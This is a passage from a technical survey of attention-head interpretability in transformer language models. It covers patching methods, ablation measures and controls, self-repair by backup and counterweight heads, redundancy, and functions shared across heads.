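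The choice between noise and swapping also affects results outside attention. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP layers in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, to find where it recalls facts, and the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. They don't conclude that the peaks from noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping gave the sharper result.

### Following one path

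Ordinary patching lets a head's new output reach everything that comes after it. Path patching sends it to only one later component. To test whether an induction head uses a previous-token head in its keys, one computes those keys as

k_j = W_K (x_j − o_j + o′_j),

where o_j is the previous-token head's output at position j in the current run and o′_j is its output at the same position in the contrasting prompt. (This leaves out normalisation, which one has to recompute.) The induction head's queries and values, and every other component that reads the previous-token head directly, still receive the original stream. The model then runs on from the induction head's new output. If the logit of "Dursley" falls, the previous-token head contributes to the prediction through the induction head's keys.

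Path patching can separate the two kinds of induction described earlier, since one depends on the path into the induction head's keys and the other on the path into its queries. Unlike a composition score, it tests whether the model uses the connection on a given input.

The drawback of this precision is the number of paths to test. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 heads and about half a million pairs of heads in different layers, and each pair can connect through the later head's queries, keys or values. A test of the direct path would also miss information that passes through an MLP or a third head on the way. Researchers therefore usually start with whole heads and follow only the paths that look promising.

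An investigation that starts by patching whole heads can miss important ones. When Zhang and Nanda measured probability or logit difference, patching whole heads detected at most one of the three main "name mover" heads. These heads are central to the task because they attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copy it. Every head detected in this comparison belonged to the set that Wang and colleagues had identified, but patching missed much of that set. Zhang and Nanda conclude that finding the whole set takes both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

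### Choosing a measure

The measured effect of an intervention also depends on which output measure is used. One such measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. To compare prompts, Zhang and Nanda rescale the effect of patching so that 0 means no change from the corrupted run and 1 means a full return to the clean one. If the difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −2 after patching, then patching the head has restored a quarter of the gap, and the rescaled effect is 0.25.

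Probability and accuracy can give a different impression of the same change. Suppose only two answers are possible and an ablation lowers the logit difference by 3:

| Logit difference | Probability of the right answer | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| From 6 to 3 | From 0.998 to 0.953 | Right both times |
| From 1 to −2 | From 0.73 to 0.12 | Changes from right to wrong |

Crosbie and Shutova's results include a case like the first row. With ten examples, Llama got 99.4 percent of the fruit and furniture pairs right, and removing the top 1 percent of induction heads lowered this only to 96.2 percent. With five examples, the same removal lowered accuracy by 11 points. The heads may have been just as useful with ten examples, but the model had a larger margin before its answers became wrong.

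Measuring probability can also miss a head that works against the right answer. In a corrupted run, that answer may already have a probability close to zero, so the head can hardly lower it further. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted prompts by swapping names, they detected only one of two heads known to work against the right answer using probability, but both using logit difference. This is one reason they recommend logit difference.

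Logit difference depends only on the two tokens being compared. If an ablation lowers the logits for "Mary" and "John" by the same amount and the model predicts "the" instead, the logit difference stays the same. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, would change because it covers the whole vocabulary. It doesn't show by itself which tokens became more or less likely, so it is best used alongside logit difference.

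A measure that subtracts one result from another can mislead too. Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, so a lower score means more in-context learning. If removing a head raises the loss by 0.3 at the 50th token and by 0.1 at the 500th, the score falls by 0.2, which counts as more in-context learning even though the model has become worse at both positions. In their small attention-only models, removing most heads other than the induction heads did seem to increase in-context learning by this measure. They suggest that the model could predict some tokens from either general knowledge or context, and that damaging its use of general knowledge left more for context to contribute.

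Percentages of a small difference can be even more misleading. Crosbie and Shutova define the benefit of examples as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. They report that when Llama judged whether film reviews were positive, removing the top 1 percent of induction heads reduced this benefit by 113 percent. But the benefit was only 2.2 points, because Llama already got 92.4 percent right without examples. With ten examples, the removal lowered accuracy from 94.6 to 92.5 percent.

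The heads mattered much more when the labels were "Foo" and "Bar" instead of "Positive" and "Negative". With these labels, removing the heads lowered accuracy from 94.0 to 70.7, while removing random heads lowered it only to 93.0. The model can learn what "Foo" means only from the examples, so this is much better evidence that the heads help it use them.

### Controls

Removing part of a model will often make it worse at something, so an ablation means little without a comparison. The usual comparison is to remove the same number of randomly chosen heads. These should come from the same layers as the heads being studied, because some layers may be more sensitive than others regardless of what their heads do.

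Crosbie and Shutova's results suggest that the choice of layers from which random heads are drawn could matter a great deal. On the repetition task with ten examples, Llama's score fell by 11.6 points when they removed a random 3 percent of its heads from the same layers as the top induction heads. It fell by only 0.1 points in a separate run that drew the random heads from any layer except the last. The second run also replaced the heads' outputs with zeros instead of averages, so location may not explain the whole difference. But someone who saw only the second control would have assumed that removing random heads is harmless. Removing the top 3 percent of induction heads lowered the score by 39.8 points, far more than even the stricter same-layer control.

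It also helps to measure something the head isn't supposed to affect. For an induction head, a natural choice is ordinary text with little repetition. If removing the head raises the loss there as much as on repeated text, the damage is probably general. For few-shot tasks, the equivalent check is to run the same task without examples. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, removing the top 1 percent of heads lowered Llama's accuracy by 6.8 points with ten examples and by 3.9 points with none. Much of the damage may therefore have been unrelated to using the examples.

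This check works only if the model's accuracy has room to fall. On a task of recognising subjective sentences, the same removal lowered accuracy by 14 points with ten examples and by nothing without them. But Llama scored only 52.6 percent without examples, and guessing would give about 50, so the result is weak evidence that the removal affects only prompts with examples.

Another control is to remove a different kind of component from the same layer. In the July preprint *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) did this in eight small models. He replaced the output of each model's top induction head with zeros and measured the drop in a score for completing copied sequences. He then did the same with the MLP in that layer and with 24 random heads. The last column shows how many standard deviations the top head's effect was above the average for the random heads.

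| Model | Cost of removing the top induction head | Cost of removing the MLP | Head compared with random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.10 | 0.26 | −0.1 |
| GPT-2 | −0.06 | 0.12 | −1.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.1 |
| OPT-125M | 0.47 | 0.14 | 9.6 |
| OPT-350M | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 1.41 | 2.16 | 0.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 1.65 | 0.65 | 4.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.09 | −0.27 | 2.1 |

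In five of the eight models, removing the MLP hurt copying more than removing the head did, so a drop in the copying score is not specific to induction heads. Copying may depend on the MLP to prepare the heads' input or process their output, or removing the MLP may disrupt everything that follows. The result doesn't show that the MLP explains copying better than the head does, because a whole MLP is a much larger component. Saldaña Ulloa therefore claims only that induction heads play a causal part in copying, not that attention matters more than the MLPs.

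Removing the top head hurt performance about as much in Pythia-70M as in Pythia-160M, but only in Pythia-160M was the effect clearly larger than that of removing a random head. Pythia-70M has just 48 heads, so the 24 random ones covered half the model and may well have included others that copying depends on. In DistilGPT-2 and Pythia-410M, the drop was tiny and nearly identical, yet it was typical of a random head in DistilGPT-2 and unusually large in Pythia-410M. With 24 random heads, the smallest possible p-value in this test is 1 in 25, or 0.04, so even the clearest results can't meet a stricter threshold.

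Saldaña Ulloa also tested Pythia-160M on an ability that its top induction head shouldn't affect. With the head removed, the model still predicted real words better than impossible letter strings, by almost exactly the same margin as before. Together with the large drop in copying, this makes it unlikely that the removal just damaged the model in general.

GPT-2's top induction head put more than 90 percent of its attention on the right token in repeated random sequences, yet removing it didn't reduce copying at all. The head may contribute nothing to copying, or other heads may do the same job or compensate once it is removed.

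## When other heads hide the effect of a removal

When removing a head does no damage, as with GPT-2's top induction head, the head may still have been contributing to the model's output. Other parts of the model may compensate for the removal, so one has to compare the head's original output with the effect of removing it.

### Direct and total effect

Suppose a model is given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and assigns "Mary" a logit 3.0 higher than "John". One head directly contributes 2.0 of that difference. Removing the head would leave 1.0 if nothing else changed, but when a researcher removes it, 2.4 remains. The head's direct effect is 2.0 but its total effect is only 0.6, because changes elsewhere in the model made up the other 1.4.

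McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, borrow the terms "direct effect" and "total effect" from the study of causation. They measure the direct effect by holding every other component at its output from the intact run, and the total effect by letting the change spread through the rest of the model. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect, which here is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4.

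Two quite different events could produce that 1.4:

| Contribution to the logit difference | Backup, before removal | Backup, after | Counterweight, before removal | Counterweight, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed head | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Later head that responds | 0 | 1.4 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Everything else | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Total | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.4 |

A later head is a backup if it starts doing what the removed head did, and a counterweight if it was already cancelling most of the removed head's output and stops when there is nothing left to cancel. A counterweight does not replace the removed head, whose net contribution in that case was never more than 0.6. The ablation gives the same number in both cases, so telling them apart requires comparing what the later heads wrote before and after the removal.

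### Backup heads

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found backup heads in GPT-2 small while studying sentences like the one about Mary and John. To check that they hadn't missed any of the name mover heads, which copy "Mary", they replaced the outputs of the three they knew about with averages. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent. When they repeated path patching on the altered model, they found that other heads were now directly raising the logit of "Mary".

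They selected the eight most influential of these and called them backup name movers. In the intact model, only four behaved much like name movers. Two attended to both names equally and copied both, one attended more to the first "John", and one seemed to track the subject of each clause. Studying only the intact model on these sentences would have given little reason to group the eight together.

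Rushing and Nanda report that backup heads also move names on ordinary text with nothing removed. Feeding these heads the residual stream that the name movers read also makes them move names on the test sentences. In an explanation they call speculative, Rushing and Nanda suggest that an early layer writes a signal that a name needs moving, and that the first head to act on the signal also cancels it. If that head were missing, the signal would stay in the stream and a later head would act on it.

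Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused this effect, because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages duplication. McGrath and colleagues found the same effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. They replaced the outputs of whole attention layers on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For layers in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. In one example, removing layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed.

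It is still unclear what triggers a backup head. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares two interventions on retrieval heads in Pythia-410M, which fetch information from earlier in the prompt. The first removes a set of these heads entirely, and the second cuts only the direct input from them to selected backup heads. The backup heads contributed more on average after the full removal, but their contribution hardly changed or fell slightly after the cut. Losing the direct input is therefore not enough to trigger them, and the signal may travel through other components.

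### Heads that suppress copying

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear example of a head that counteracts earlier layers, in layer 10 of GPT-2 small. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour repeating "love". The head attends back to "love" because the model is about to predict it, and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers removed everything the head does except this mechanism, 76.9 percent of its direct effect on the model's predictions over ordinary web text remained. The head also has the model's strongest anti-copying score on repeated random tokens, so copy suppression may explain some of the "anti-copying" heads that Olsson and colleagues left unexplained.

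In the sentences about Mary and John, this head and a similar one in layer 11 lower the logit of "Mary" because the name movers are raising it. Removing the name movers makes both heads attend to "Mary" less and suppress it less. McDougall and colleagues calculated that this weaker suppression accounts for 39 percent of the compensation in later components. Backup heads instead attend to "Mary" more after the removal, and raise its logit.

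A counterweight can make up only so much, because suppression can't fall below zero. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The net backup response grew as the removals went on, while the suppression shrank and had almost disappeared by the tenth.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair comes from counterweights already at work in the intact model. It finds seven heads in the indirect-object task whose response follows a regular law as the size of the intervention changes, and reports that all seven are such counterweights. The law doesn't cover every head that responds, so some of the others may be genuine backups.

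### Normalisation and MLPs

Some compensation involves no other head. Removing a head usually shortens the final stream, because the head's output tends to point in a similar direction to the rest. The final normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If this number is σ before the removal and σ′ after it, Rushing and Nanda show that for a head with no later components to affect,

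change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × original logit + (σ/σ′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the right token's logit is 15 above the average, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and σ/σ′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the 2 percent change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. The same rescaling adds only 0.06 to a logit difference of 3.0, which is another reason to prefer logit differences.

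Rushing and Nanda could observe this in isolation because Pythia models run each layer's attention and MLP side by side, so only the final normalisation comes after a head in the last layer. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, they looked at the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The stream's spread shrank on 91 percent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from another text, on 99 percent when they replaced it with its average, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. Across models, normalisation made up for roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect in many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough indication. Holding the normalisation at its value from the intact run removes this source of compensation.

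MLPs can also compensate for a removal. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLPs often lower the logit of the model's top-ranked token, and lower it less when an attention layer that promotes the token is removed. For removals at layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from MLPs. Rushing and Nanda traced much of the compensation for single-head removals to a few neurons at a time. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron restored at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases they examined. But the neurons differ from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16 percent of tokens, so switching off a fixed set of neurons can't prevent the compensation.

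No single correction factor can adjust for self-repair either. When Rushing and Nanda removed each head of Pythia-1B in turn and averaged over a million tokens, self-repair was common but incomplete. In another Pythia model, it varied enormously from token to token, and sometimes the right token's logit rose after they removed a head that had been promoting it. They also remark, without testing it systematically, that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. If that is right, the lack of damage from removing GPT-2's top induction head needs another explanation.

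### Redundancy and joint removal

One possible explanation for a hidden effect is that another head was already doing the same thing before the removal. Neither head has to change when the other is removed. Their outputs add up in the stream, so if each contributes 1.5 to a logit, removing one still lowers the logit by 1.5. The duplication hides the loss only if a later step saturates. Suppose two earlier heads each add 6 to an induction head's attention score for the right token, while five other positions score 0. The right token gets a weight of more than 0.999 with both heads, 0.99 with one, and 0.17 with neither.

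Recording the other heads' outputs before and after a removal can distinguish existing redundancy from compensation triggered by the removal. If another head writes more afterward, the removal triggered the increase. If the other heads write the same as before and the prediction survives, the redundancy already existed.

Removing heads together answers a different question, whether either head is enough or the model needs both. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) sets up the possible cases with two heads that each write 1 and a function that combines them. When the model needs both, for example, the function subtracts 1 from their sum and sets negative results to zero. The losses are then:

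| Arrangement | Loss without head 1 | Loss without head 2 | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each head adds its own share | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Either head is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The model needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The joint loss is larger than the sum of the separate losses if either head is enough, and smaller if the model needs both. Papers use conflicting names for these results. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026), which removes heads and MLP components from medical language models, calls a joint effect below the sum "redundancy", whereas other work uses the word for a joint effect above the sum. Comparing the joint loss and the two separate losses is safer than comparing the labels.

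The choice of measure can also hide a head's effect. Suppose the right token's logit leads all the others combined by 10, and two heads each add 6 to that lead. Removing one head lowers the token's probability only from almost 1 to 0.98, while removing both lowers it to 0.12. Measured by probability or loss, the heads look like substitutes, although their effects on the logit add up.

Joint removal can reveal heads that single removals miss. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) studied pairs among ten heads of the indirect-object circuit. Two of the three main name movers and a previous-token head in layer 4 had almost no effect when removed alone but contributed clearly in pairs. Testing every pair, let alone every larger group, soon becomes impractical. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes a known set of heads, then ranks the remaining components by how much their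 ablation effects have grown. It recovers the known backup name movers and proves that measuring single components in the intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

### Finding a group from the weights

Another approach is to choose the group before removing anything. Richard Zhe Wang (2026), who had no part in the study of name movers, does this from the weights alone in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*. He extends composition scores to every pair in which one component writes to the stream and a later one reads from it. For matrices oriented at random in a stream of d dimensions, the average squared score is exactly 1/d. This baseline is too lenient for choosing links, because nearly half of GPT-2 small's head pairs score well above it. Wang therefore compares each pair with others that connect through the same input (queries, keys or values)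 and are the same number of layers apart. He keeps the pairs that stand out, with a correction meant to limit false discoveries to 5 percent. In GPT-2 small, this leaves 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections.

Wang then links two heads if they have at least one such connection, gives more weight to links with two or three, and runs a standard algorithm that looks for groups with unusually many internal links. It finds five groups. One has 30 heads, including all five of the heads that score highest for induction on repeated random tokens. These five heads were grouped together in all ten runs with different random seeds. Wang chose this group for ablation because it contained them, so the choice depended on behaviour even though the grouping used only weights.

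The test gives the model 128 random tokens and then repeats them. The copying gain, which is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second, is 12.40 nats in the intact model. Wang chose sets of heads, replaced each head's weighted value vector with its average, and measured how much of the gain disappeared. For each set, he did the same with five random sets of the same size from the same layers.

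| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Number | Copying gain lost (%) | Median for random sets (%) | Rise in loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top induction heads | 5 | 60.8 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Previous-token head | 1 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| The other members | 24 | 13.5 | 5.6 | 0.21 |
| All except the induction heads | 25 | 72.9 | 2.8 | 0.31 |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7 | 1.9 | 0.51 |

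The previous-token head has the strongest key connection to all five induction heads, yet removing it does only 1.9 percent damage. Removing the 24 other members does 13.5 percent. The sum is 15.4 percent, but removing all 25 heads together does 72.9 percent. One would expect this if the other members still largely work without the previous-token head, and it still largely works without them. Some of the excess over 15.4 percent could come from measuring loss instead of logits. The figure for the 24 heads is also less certain, because one of its five random sets did more damage, at 36.1 percent.

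The five induction heads and the other 25 heads show the opposite relation. The losses from removing each group separately sum to 133.7 percent, but removing both groups together causes a loss of only 94.7 percent. Some overlap is inevitable because the loss can hardly exceed 100 percent, but the overlap is also consistent with a chain in which the induction heads need information from the other heads.

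Removing the whole group hardly changed the loss on the first block but raised the loss on the second from 0.21 to 11.76 nats, so the model had almost stopped copying. The removal also raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, which lowered the geometric mean probability of the correct token to about 60 percent of its former value. The group therefore does more than copy repeated sequences.

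Wang repeated the test on five other models. The table shows the percentage of the copying gain lost. The last two columns show medians for random sets of heads, drawn either from the same layers as the group or only from heads outside it.

| Model | Heads in group | Top five induction heads | Whole group | Random, same layers | Random, outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8 | 94.7 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
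| GPT-2 Medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7 | 93.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 184 of 720 | 3.6 | 108.5 | 20.3 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7 | 101.3 | 97.1 | 63.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0 | 86.2 | 27.4 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3 | 97.1 | 90.5 | 2.9 |

Only the two smaller GPT-2 models give a clean result. In GPT-2 Large, the group is a quarter of all the heads, and removing it damages the model generally, raising the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats. The drop of more than 100 percent in copying means the model predicted the second block worse than the first. In GPT-Neo, removing random sets of heads also destroys most of the copying, and Wang presents that model as a caveat.

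In Pythia-2.8B, the group contains so many heads that the random sets from the same layers had to include 222 of them, which makes the 90.5 percent for those sets hard to interpret. Removing sets from outside the group did little harm, but those sets don't match the group's distribution across layers. Removing 43 percent of a model's heads also shows little about which of them copying depends on.

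In GPT-2 Medium, removing the top five induction heads causes a loss of only 4.7 percent, which Wang takes as an extreme case of compensation. The explanation may be simpler, because he removes five heads from every model regardless of its size, and a model with 384 heads may well have many more than five that do induction. The others could have been copying all along, or they could have begun to write more once the five were gone. The losses alone don't show which happened, because that depends on what the remaining heads wrote before and after the removal.

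## Functions shared between heads, and heads with several functions

Backup and duplicate heads can each do a job alone, but heads can also share a function that no single head performs, which researchers call head superposition. Suppose head 1 writes (1, 1) on some input and head 2 writes (1, −1), so the layer writes (2, 0). Head 1 alone raises the second axis and head 2 alone lowers it, but the layer leaves it unchanged. Removing head 2 makes the second axis go up by 1, which misleadingly looks like causal evidence that head 2's function is to lower it.

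If the two heads always attend to the same positions, the split between them is arbitrary, and their opposite effects on the second axis only reflect that split. Heads with different attention patterns are more interesting, because a model can combine them differently on different inputs.

### More patterns than heads

One head can't complete both "keep it in mind" and "keep it at bay" without also promoting the mixed-up versions. Two heads can complete both phrases, and even a third, "keep it under wraps". Let head 1 attend to "keep" from "in" and "under", and let head 2 attend to it from "at" and "under", with these effects on the logits:

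| | "mind" | "bay" | "wraps" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 3 | −3 | 2 |
| Head 2 | −3 | 3 | 2 |
| Both together | 0 | 0 | 4 |

After "in", only head 1 is active, and "mind" has the highest logit. After "at", only head 2 is active, and "bay" has the highest logit. After "under", both heads are active, their effects on "mind" and "bay" cancel, and "wraps" has the highest logit.

Head 1 favours "mind" after both "in" and "under", so someone who studied only prompts with "in" would wrongly label it the "keep in mind" head, and removing it would seem to confirm the label. After "under", the model correctly predicts "wraps" only because head 2 is also active. Neither head favours "wraps" by itself, so a search through the heads one at a time would not find where the model stores "keep under wraps".

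Jermyn, Olah and Conerly, in *Further investigation of attention superposition* (2024), set up a more general version. They define several "true" attention features, each with its own attention pattern and its own fixed, random OV weights, and train a model with fewer heads to represent them all. In one experiment with five features, the trained model's geometry strongly resembled that of earlier toy models of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by spreading them out at angles, like the corners of a pentagon in a plane. This works when only a few features are active at a time, because they then rarely interfere.

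In small trained models too, single heads perform some functions and several heads share others. One model, with a single layer of four heads and no MLP, learned five patterns that all began with the same token, such as "0 … 1" followed by 6 and "0 … 2" followed by 7. Switching off the heads in different combinations showed that each of four patterns had a head that could complete it alone, while the fifth was spread across all four heads.

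A gated attention block can separate such patterns again. It is a replacement layer that learns to produce the same outputs as the original layer, in this case with twice as many heads. For every pair of positions, each head has a gate between 0 and 1 that multiplies its attention weight. Training penalises open gates in a way that discourages heads from sharing a pattern, since the penalty is 1 for one fully open gate but about 1.59 for two half-open gates. In the replacement for the four-head model, each of the five patterns had a head that could complete it alone. The method needs at least as many heads as there are patterns, and the number of patterns in a real language model is unknown. It also can't separate a function that spans several layers.

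A function can involve several heads without being in superposition. In a two-head version of this kind of task, researchers at first thought they saw superposition, but then found that one head gave a default answer and the other cancelled it when an exception applied. The heads had looked entangled because the researchers had listed the patterns separately instead of as a rule with exceptions, which is how the model had learned them.

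### Dividing attention by preference

A task can also require more than one head because its answer depends on two earlier tokens at once. The simplest case is XOR, which is 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. *Attention-based representations for multi-task computation* (2026) cites a proof by Viswanathan that no single head followed by a linear classifier can compute XOR.

The case where the current token is always the same shows why. The head's output is then a sum of one contribution from each bit, divided by a positive total. The classifier checks whether the output passes a threshold, and multiplying by that total turns the check into f(first bit) + g(second bit) > 0. XOR needs f(0) + g(1) and f(1) + g(0) to be positive, and f(0) + g(0) and f(1) + g(1) not to be. Both pairs add up to f(0) + f(1) + g(0) + g(1), which would have to be positive for the first pair and not positive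 for the second, so no choice of f and g works.

Two heads can together detect whether an input contains both a 0 and a 1. Head 1 attends to a 1 if there is one, and head 2 attends to a 0 if there is one. When they read a 1, head 1 writes +1 and head 2 writes −1. Neither writes anything when it reads a 0. Their outputs therefore sum to 1 if the input contains both digits, and to 0 otherwise.

| Bits | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum |
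|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of each | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Head 1 computes whether at least one bit is 1, and head 2 computes, with a minus sign, whether both bits are 1. The sum of their outputs is XOR, which neither head computes alone. The limit on a single head also depends on what comes after it. If a neural network replaces the linear classifier, it can compute almost any function of the head's output, given enough dimensions or numerical precision.

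Small one-layer models have learned the same trick on a larger task, in which the right answer depends on an unordered pair of signals, each a number from 1 to 4. In one model, the first head attended to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The second head's order was 1, 4, 3, 2. If the text contains 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3. It would have attended to a 2 if there were one, so it promotes only the answers for 3 with 1, 3 or 4. The second head attends to 4 and promotes the answers for 4 with 2, 3 or 4. The answer for 3 and 4 is the only one that both heads promote.

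A single head with four or more dimensions can also solve this task, but models with two such heads still split it between them. So a function shared between heads isn't evidence that the model lacked the capacity to perform it in one.

### A task with a known solution

Nobody knows the correct list of functions in a language model, so a head that looks meaningless may have several functions, perform part of one, or only look meaningless because the researcher has divided the computation in the wrong way. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* avoids this problem by using artificial sequences generated by independent hidden processes, or factors, each of which a model has to track to predict the sequences well. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) had reported that models trained on such data represent the factors in orthogonal subspaces of the residual stream,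 so one might expect the attention heads to divide the work by factor too.

They don't have to. If P_k picks out the part of a vector that lies in factor k's subspace, the attention layer's update to that factor at position i is

Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij P_k W_OV^h x_j.

The theory fixes only this sum for each factor.

Suppose, for example, that factor 1 needs weights of 0.8 and 0.2 on two earlier tokens, and factor 2 needs 0.2 and 0.8. One solution gives each factor its own head, with those weights as the head's attention pattern. In another, head 1 attends only to the first token and head 2 only to the second. Head 1 passes 0.8 of what it reads to factor 1 and 0.2 to factor 2, and head 2 does the reverse. Both solutions make the same predictions, but in the second, neither head's attention pattern matches the weights either factor needs.

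The trained heads ranged from handling one factor to contributing to several, so their individual attention patterns could be impossible to interpret. To recover the computation in such cases, the paper introduces effective subspace attention, a measure that combines each head's attention with what its OV weights pass on to a factor's subspace. In the made-up example, adding up attention this way gives 0.8 and 0.2 for factor 1 under both solutions.

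*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes a case in which one function has to be split between heads. For some settings of the hidden process, the correct update gives earlier tokens weights of alternating sign, such as 1, −0.5, 0.25 and −0.125. One head can't produce this pattern because attention weights can't be negative. Models with one head learned an incomplete representation of the process and predicted worse. Models with two heads reached the predicted solution, and the two heads' average attention patterns supplied its positive and negative parts. A plot of only one of these heads would show attention that skips some tokens, but not the subtraction that explains the gaps.

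These experiments show that heads can share functions even when the underlying functions are fully separate, but not how common this is in language models, which have far more heads and a much less orderly task.

### Autoencoders that combine heads

One way to look for shared functions in a language model is to learn new units that can draw on any head. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder on the concatenated z vectors of each layer of GPT-2 small, and of one layer in each of two other models. To measure how well an autoencoder reproduces a layer, they compared the model's loss when the layer's z vectors were replaced with the reconstruction and when they were replaced with zeros. If zeros raise the loss from 3.0 to 4.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 3.2, the autoencoder has recovered 80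 percent of the loss. The figure ranged from 76 to 99 percent across the layers of GPT-2 small, and was 75 percent in the one layer they tried in Gemma-2B. These figures somewhat overstate the quality of the reconstructions if zeroing a whole layer does unusual damage, because almost any reconstruction then looks good by comparison.

The researchers found hundreds of induction features, each for a particular next token. One in a small two-layer model becomes active when "blackboard" has appeared earlier and the current token is "black", which makes "board" the likely next token. In a million tokens of text, they found 68 places where this pattern was present but the feature was inactive. In many of these, the text supported a different next token more strongly.

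The features also helped explain why models have so many seemingly redundant induction heads. Some heads respond mainly when a long run of preceding tokens matches, while others generally need only a short match. The standard test, which repeats a random sequence exactly, can't show this difference well because a few tokens into the second copy, long and short matches both point to the same token. Heads that look like duplicates on this test may therefore behave differently on ordinary text.

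An autoencoder trained on a layer's output can't show which earlier position a feature came from without further analysis. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn and colleagues introduced a multitoken transcoder, which builds the link to earlier positions into each feature. It computes a feature's strength at each earlier position, moves it with a fixed combination of the original heads' attention patterns, and writes the result at the current position. The weights can be negative, so a feature may depend on one head's pattern minus another's.

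To test for head superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. At the same error, this restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features per token, and its features attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. The unrestricted version should do at least as well even without superposition, because it can also use one head per feature, so the evidence is the size of the gap. The researchers consider it moderate support for superposition and describe all of these results as preliminary.

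They also found signs of sharing between layers. In a model with 18 layers, they trained one autoencoder on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10, which had the clearest induction heads. It needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. Some of this reduction could come from both layers carrying the same information forward, which isn't quite the same as sharing a computation.

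Induction was one of the more orderly cases. The induction features relied mainly on heads the researchers already knew to be induction heads, and many combined those heads in nearly identical proportions. These features seemed to share attention patterns and differ mostly in the information they moved.

Because the transcoders use the original heads' attention patterns, they don't show why a head attends where it does. The team also tried to reconstruct attention patterns from matched pairs of query and key features, but had difficulty getting the normalised error below about 0.25 with a reasonable number of active features. In almost every version, roughly a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. Some matched surnames or words for directions instead of identical tokens.

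### Replacing a layer with thousands of narrow heads

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, go further and learn new attention patterns. Their method, Lorsa, trains a replacement layer to predict the original layer's output from the same input. It replaces the 12 heads in a layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000, and the 32 heads in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B with about 32,000. Each new head can write along only one direction, and at each token the layer keeps only the most active heads, 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama.

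In one comparison, the Lorsa replacement left about 11 percent of the variance in the layer's output unexplained. This rose to 12.4 percent when the researchers forced it to use the original heads' query and key weights, so it had learned something about where to attend that those weights didn't supply. Lorsa generally left more unexplained than an autoencoder trained on the same layer, but the autoencoder's task is easier because it receives the output it has to reproduce, while Lorsa has to compute that output from the input.

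The new heads include much more specific versions of the induction head, such as ones for the token "you", for surnames and for Italian text. The "you" head attends to "you" when the token before it matches the current one, for example "thank" or "with". It draws almost equally on two original heads in layer 5 of Pythia-160M. Both were among the five original heads that contributed most to induction in measurements by He and colleagues, although one scored 4.00 and the other only 0.62. Removing either head would therefore affect this small function and many others.

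An appendix to the paper reports how many original heads each new head in Pythia-160M draws on, counting the smallest group that supplies at least 90 percent of the new head's output. About half of the new heads draw on one original head, a quarter on two, an eighth on three, and an eighth on more than three. The main text gives the share that draws on several heads as about 25 percent, not half, so the exact proportion is uncertain.

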